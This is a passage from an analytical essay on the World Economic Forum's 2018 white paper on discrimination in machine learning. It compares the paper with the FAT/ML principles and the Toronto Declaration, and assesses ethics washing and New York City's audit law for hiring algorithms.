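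The wording is close to that of an earlier document. FAT/ML, a series of academic workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, published a set of principles for accountable algorithms that grew out of a 2016 meeting in Germany. Under its principle of responsibility, organisations should provide "externally visible avenues of redress" for adverse effects and designate someone internally to ensure "timely remedy". Under its principle of explainability, they should give explanations that end users can follow. The council said it was drawing on existing work, and in the Quartz article Kochi mentioned FAT/ML among the groups already developing standards.

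The council kept FAT/ML's call for visible and timely redress, but its principle, at least as OpenGov Asia reported it, does not require a designated person. That is a loss, because a named official gives complainants someone to write to and the company someone to hold responsible. FAT/ML, however, has no counterpart to active inclusion or to questioning whether to use a system at all. It also makes accuracy and auditability separate principles, whereas the council covered audits in its advice on company practice.

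FAT/ML used both "redress" and "remedy" in the same sentence, which may help explain why accounts of the white paper differ. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of ethics guidelines from around the world, cites seven that call for redress and two that call for remedy, with one document in both groups. "Remedy" is the usual word in the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The choice of word does not seem to affect what the council's principle requires.

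The principle is hardest to apply where it refers to disparate impact. Disparate impact appears in figures for whole groups, but the person complaining sees only her own refusal. Each of the ten good payers whom the bank wrongly refused in the first group would have to show that she would have repaid a loan she never received, which is difficult. She also cannot show that the refusals fall unevenly, because she has no access to the other 199 files. The bank could find the pattern if it holds the necessary data, but it might not be allowed to use that data under Sinha's version of active inclusion.

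Even a successful complaint may leave the model unchanged. The council asked for redress of discriminatory "outputs", which a bank could provide by granting the one loan without correcting its model. The bank would then refuse the next applicant with the same file. Derek Mobley's allegation against Workday raises a further problem because it involves many employers and one supplier. An applicant who appealed to the employers would have to win the same argument with each of them. If the applicant went to the supplier instead, it might respond that the employers made the decisions.

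## What the paper asks of companies, and how it was received

The council recommended three steps for putting its principles into practice, according to extracts at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. A company should identify the human rights risks linked to its business, take effective action to prevent and mitigate them, and be transparent about both efforts. These are the usual steps of human rights due diligence.

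Kochi broke them down into eight recommendations in Quartz. Companies should map the risks of a system before release, throughout its life and again for each new use. The check for each new use is easy to neglect because a model that has worked well in one setting looks safe. The pneumonia case shows that it may not be safe in another.

The council also wanted common standards for judging whether training data are adequate and whether they are biased, with companies and outside groups agreeing on them together, as OpenGov Asia reported. One thing such a standard could set is a minimum number of people from each group. Suppose a lender runs its model on the files of 25 rural borrowers who repaid their loans, and the model would have refused 5 of them, or 20 percent. The usual margin of error is

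1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25) ≈ 0.16

so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 4 and 36 percent. With 2,500 such borrowers the range would shrink to roughly 18 to 22 percent. A minimum would do nothing about the firm that promoted few women, though, since its records could be plentiful and still mislead.

The council recommended that companies adopt internal codes of conduct and incentives. Kochi wanted companies to decide in advance how they would hold each person involved in a discriminatory model responsible. Incentives matter because a lender that rewards its engineers only for reducing defaults gives them no reason to care about refusing applicants who would have repaid. However, personal blame could make engineers reluctant to look for bias in their own work. Kochi also recommended that models have "editability", the property that let the pneumonia researchers correct a single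 weight.

The most demanding measure is for companies to work with certified third-party auditors to monitor their systems and report what they find, and to publish the audit results with their own response. The council wanted large multinationals to go first. Publishing the response is a good idea because a company that disputes a finding then has to do so in public. OpenGov Asia's summary doesn't identify who would certify the auditors or what standard they would apply. If the company chooses and pays its auditor, certification is one of the few protections against an overly favorable result.

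### The case for starting with companies

The council's argument that regulation lags behind technology is stronger than it may sound. According to Sinha, it blamed the lack of adequate regulation on weak government capacity and political turmoil as well as on the speed of technical change. In a country with those problems, if companies don't act, no one may act for many years. A multinational can apply one standard everywhere it operates, and it already has the data, code and staff that a regulator would need access to before it could test anything.

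Governments keep their own duties when companies are asked to act. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company's responsibility to respect human rights exists whether or not the state meets its obligations. The council accepted that governments and international organisations have a role, and it cited Germany's law on self-driving vehicles as an example of regulators anticipating a technology.

Events have supported the prediction of delay. The European Union adopted its AI Act six years after the white paper and has since postponed the main rules for hiring and credit software to December 2027. But even without special rules, machine learning was always subject to other laws. Derek Mobley is suing Workday over discrimination by race, age and disability, and American law restricted employers from discriminating on those grounds decades before anyone sold such software.

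Competition is a harder problem, as the council's Mexican insurance case shows. An insurer with equal numbers of healthy customers, who cost it 100 a year each, and sick ones, who cost 500, can charge everyone 300 and break even. If a rival uses machine learning to pick out the healthy customers and offers them cover for 150, they will leave, and the first insurer will have to charge the sick customers 500 despite its good intentions. Only a rule that binds both insurers would keep the common price.

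Schwarz (2019), in the law journal note *Human vs. Machine*, also started from the premise that law has fallen behind, but proposed other remedies that would put outside pressure on multinationals. The World Bank would limit loans for projects whose use of AI could harm human rights, and the United States would use the Global Magnitsky Act to freeze the assets of companies that commit abuses through AI.

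### Coverage and later use

Most of the press coverage in 2018 summarised the paper without assessing it. The day after the launch, Modern Diplomacy's *New Principles to Make Machine Learning More Human* (2018) repeated the wording of the Forum's press release, including that the Forum had published the paper "today". The trade site HR Dive summarised the Quartz article, so its account came from the council's own co-chair. It also described the imagined insurance and credit scenarios and said in the same passage that such things had already happened plenty of times, which made the scenarios easier to mistake for real cases.

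The World Economic Forum's *Why embracing human rights will ensure AI works for all*, an article from April 2018, covers the four principles in turn but changes what the council said about fairness. The council had asked developers to choose a definition of fairness. The article instead discusses correcting bias in training data, which is easier to describe but leaves out the conflict between definitions.

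Later references to the paper are mainly in catalogues and reference lists. The Future Skills Centre, a Canadian research and funding body, lists it, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published extracts. Neither is evidence that a company changed a system or that a court or government relied on the paper. Its practical effect is unknown, since a company that adopted one of its measures might not have recorded the source.

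The Forum returned to the subject through a different group, its council on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity. The Forum's *White papers* includes a paper in which 24 experts agreed on an approach to teaching employees about fairness in AI. The Forum's summary refers to the need for "a set of robust AI fairness principles" and doesn't mention the four it had published in 2018. In 2022 the Forum also issued a blueprint for equity and inclusion in AI. The shared subject alone doesn't show that either document built on the white paper.

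### The Toronto Declaration

On 16 May 2018, two months after the white paper came out, Amnesty International and Access Now published the Toronto Declaration on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. Its advice to companies is very similar to the council's.

| | White paper | Toronto Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Human rights risks linked to business operations | Potential discriminatory outcomes |
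| Act | Prevent and mitigate the risks | Prevent and mitigate discrimination, and track responses |
| Be transparent | About efforts to identify, prevent and mitigate risks | About efforts to identify, prevent and mitigate discrimination |
| Outside audits | By certified auditors, with results and the company's response made public | By independent auditors, for systems with a significant risk of human rights abuses |
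| When to hold back | Leaders question the use of a system that cannot explain its decisions where rights are at stake | The company does not deploy a system whose risk is too high or impossible to mitigate |

The last row shows the biggest difference in the advice to companies. Under the white paper, a company can "question" a profitable system and still keep it, but under the Toronto Declaration it should not deploy a system whose risks it cannot reduce. The Declaration also calls for more disclosure. Where there is a risk of discrimination, a company may have to publish technical details and samples of its training data, which would raise privacy problems for a lender.

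The Declaration also has a long part on states, which has no real counterpart in the white paper. States must not use discriminatory tools or require companies to use them. They must investigate systems for risks, before buying them where possible and for as long as they use them. They should disclose where public bodies use machine learning and avoid inscrutable systems altogether in high-risk settings. They must also protect people from discrimination by companies, including through binding laws. The part on states fills a gap in the white paper's treatment of criminal justice, where courts and police forces make the decisions.

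A declaration by campaign groups cannot bind a state, but its drafters argued that human rights treaties already do, and that the duties in them apply to machine learning as they do to anything else. They also went further than the council on remedies, saying that states should provide compensation where appropriate, sanctions against those responsible and "guarantees of non-repetition". Such guarantees would address, for example, a bank that grants one applicant's loan after a complaint but does not change its model.

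It is not certain how the two documents came to be so alike, but both draw on the UN Guiding Principles, which set out much the same steps, and this explains a good deal of the similarity. The Forum's April article traced the white paper's four principles to the Guiding Principles. Sherif Elsayed-Ali, then at Amnesty, traced the Declaration's company duties to them in OpenGlobalRights' *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*.

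The Guiding Principles don't explain the wording as well. The Declaration defines due diligence in almost exactly the words of Sinha's summary of the white paper, including the phrase "proactive and reactive steps". The footnote to that definition points to a 2018 Council of Europe recommendation on internet companies, so both groups may have adapted a third text. One group may also have seen the other's draft, or somebody may have worked on both.

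Elsayed-Ali is the most likely person to have worked on both the white paper and the Toronto Declaration. The contributor list on the Declaration's website, *Authors*, includes him on the steering committee and at the drafting meeting held the day before publication. His RightsCon biography says he later co-chaired a Forum council on human rights and technology. These roles don't show that he worked on the white paper. Kochi and Posner are not on the Declaration's list.

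In the PDF copy, Amnesty International's *The Toronto Declaration* (2021), a note on earlier work lists the FAT/ML principles, the engineering association IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the Montreal Declaration and the Asilomar AI Principles, but not the white paper. The note offers these only as examples, so the omission doesn't prove that the drafters hadn't read the white paper. Elsayed-Ali's article, from that August, doesn't mention the white paper either, and he wrote that human rights standards had been largely missing from the debate on AI ethics. The evidence is too weak to say that the Declaration derives from the white paper, though the similarity between them deserves an explanation.

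### One of 84 guidelines

By 2019 the white paper was one of many documents on AI ethics. In their paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena looked for every set of ethical principles for AI that an institution had issued in one of five European languages. No database of such documents existed, so they checked web pages that collected them, ran Google searches and followed up the references in what they found. They stopped on 23 April 2019 with 84 documents. One researcher labelled passages in the documents, and two then grouped the labels about ethics into broader principles.

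Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them. Even documents that used the same words differed on what they meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Some assigned "responsibility" to developers, for example, and others to designers, institutions or a whole industry. Some remedies also conflicted. Collecting more data to reduce bias is hard to combine with giving people more control over their data, and the consent rule in Sinha's summary would create this conflict for a single company.

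The count of 68 depends on a broad category, justice and fairness, which covered inclusion, redress, remedy and non-discrimination, among other things. Three of the council's four principles would therefore fall into it, and a document that mentioned only one of them would count as agreeing with a document that contained all three.

Jobin and colleagues cited the white paper in their review for proposals including audits, technical standards, the involvement of civil society and the right to redress. The proposals for audits came mostly from data protection offices and non-profit groups, so on this point the council was closer to the regulators than to the companies it was advising. Only five of the 84 documents reviewed were aimed specifically at the private sector. The review is evidence that researchers noticed the white paper and could compare it with similar documents, but it didn't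 measure whether anyone followed the recommendations.

The researchers also found no guidelines from within Africa or South America, apart from those of international bodies. The council shared that weakness to some extent, since it rightly worried about Indonesia and Mexico but did so in a paper from a Swiss organisation. It would have been reasonable to ask for active inclusion in the guidelines themselves.

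### Voluntary ethics as a way to avoid law

As organisations issued these documents, critics began to suspect that doing so was too convenient for companies. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that companies and governments often treat ethics as an easy alternative to regulation, and that this puts fundamental rights at risk. DataEthics' *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quoted Wagner's example of a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team, who stressed how ethically the company behaved while blaming the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

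In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) asks whether guidelines influence developers' decisions and answers, "No, most often not." Hagendorff argues that ethics has no strong means of enforcement, and that this appeals to companies because their own codes suggest to legislators that specific laws are unnecessary.

Hagendorff and Wagner were both criticising a general practice. Hagendorff did not include the white paper among the 21 guidelines he compared, probably because he left out texts on a single aspect of AI ethics. Wagner's argument is about the use of ethics in place of law rather than about the Forum. It would be a mistake to quote either as a verdict on the council's work, though their criticism may still apply to it.

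According to Sinha, the council called for "more active self-governance by private companies". But a company could adopt and announce a code of conduct without changing anything it does. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* adds that rules written by an industry can become the basis of later law without any democratic debate. For example, if lenders largely wrote the standard for adequate training data, a regulator short of expertise might simply adopt it.

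The council has a fair defence. It based its advice on human rights, which governments have already accepted as law, rather than on values that each company picks for itself. It didn't argue against regulation. The published audits would also give outsiders evidence to contradict a company, which a code of conduct would not. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against the opposite error of dismissing ethics because companies have misused the word. But the defence depends heavily on the audits, because without them the company would be the main judge of its own conduct.

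### New York City makes audits compulsory

New York City has enacted a law close to what the council proposed. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

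The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool selected 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 80 of 100 from another, the first group's ratio would be 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. American regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but under Local Law 144 an employer can publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool.

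The city therefore chose a definition itself, which the council had left to developers, and based it on selection rates. It asked for less in other respects, since the auditor needs no certificate and the employer need not publish a response. The tests cover sex, race and ethnicity but not disability or age, so they would miss two of the three kinds of discrimination that Mobley alleges.

Few employers have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5 percent, and notices to candidates from 13. These figures don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used such tools, and each employer decides for itself whether its software assists a decision "substantially" enough to count. An employer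 that expects an embarrassing ratio has a reason to decide that its software doesn't count, and outsiders can't distinguish it from an employer with nothing to report.

Enforcement has not resolved this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Rejected applicants were unlikely to complain about software they didn't know an employer had used, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the right office.

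Voluntary audits would probably fare worse, at least among employers with no reputation to protect. The large multinationals that the council wanted to go first are more likely to carry them out, because customers and investors watch them. Even for these companies, the New York experience suggests two changes to the council's proposal: someone other than the company should decide which systems need an audit, and a company that believes it has nothing to audit should have to say so publicly.
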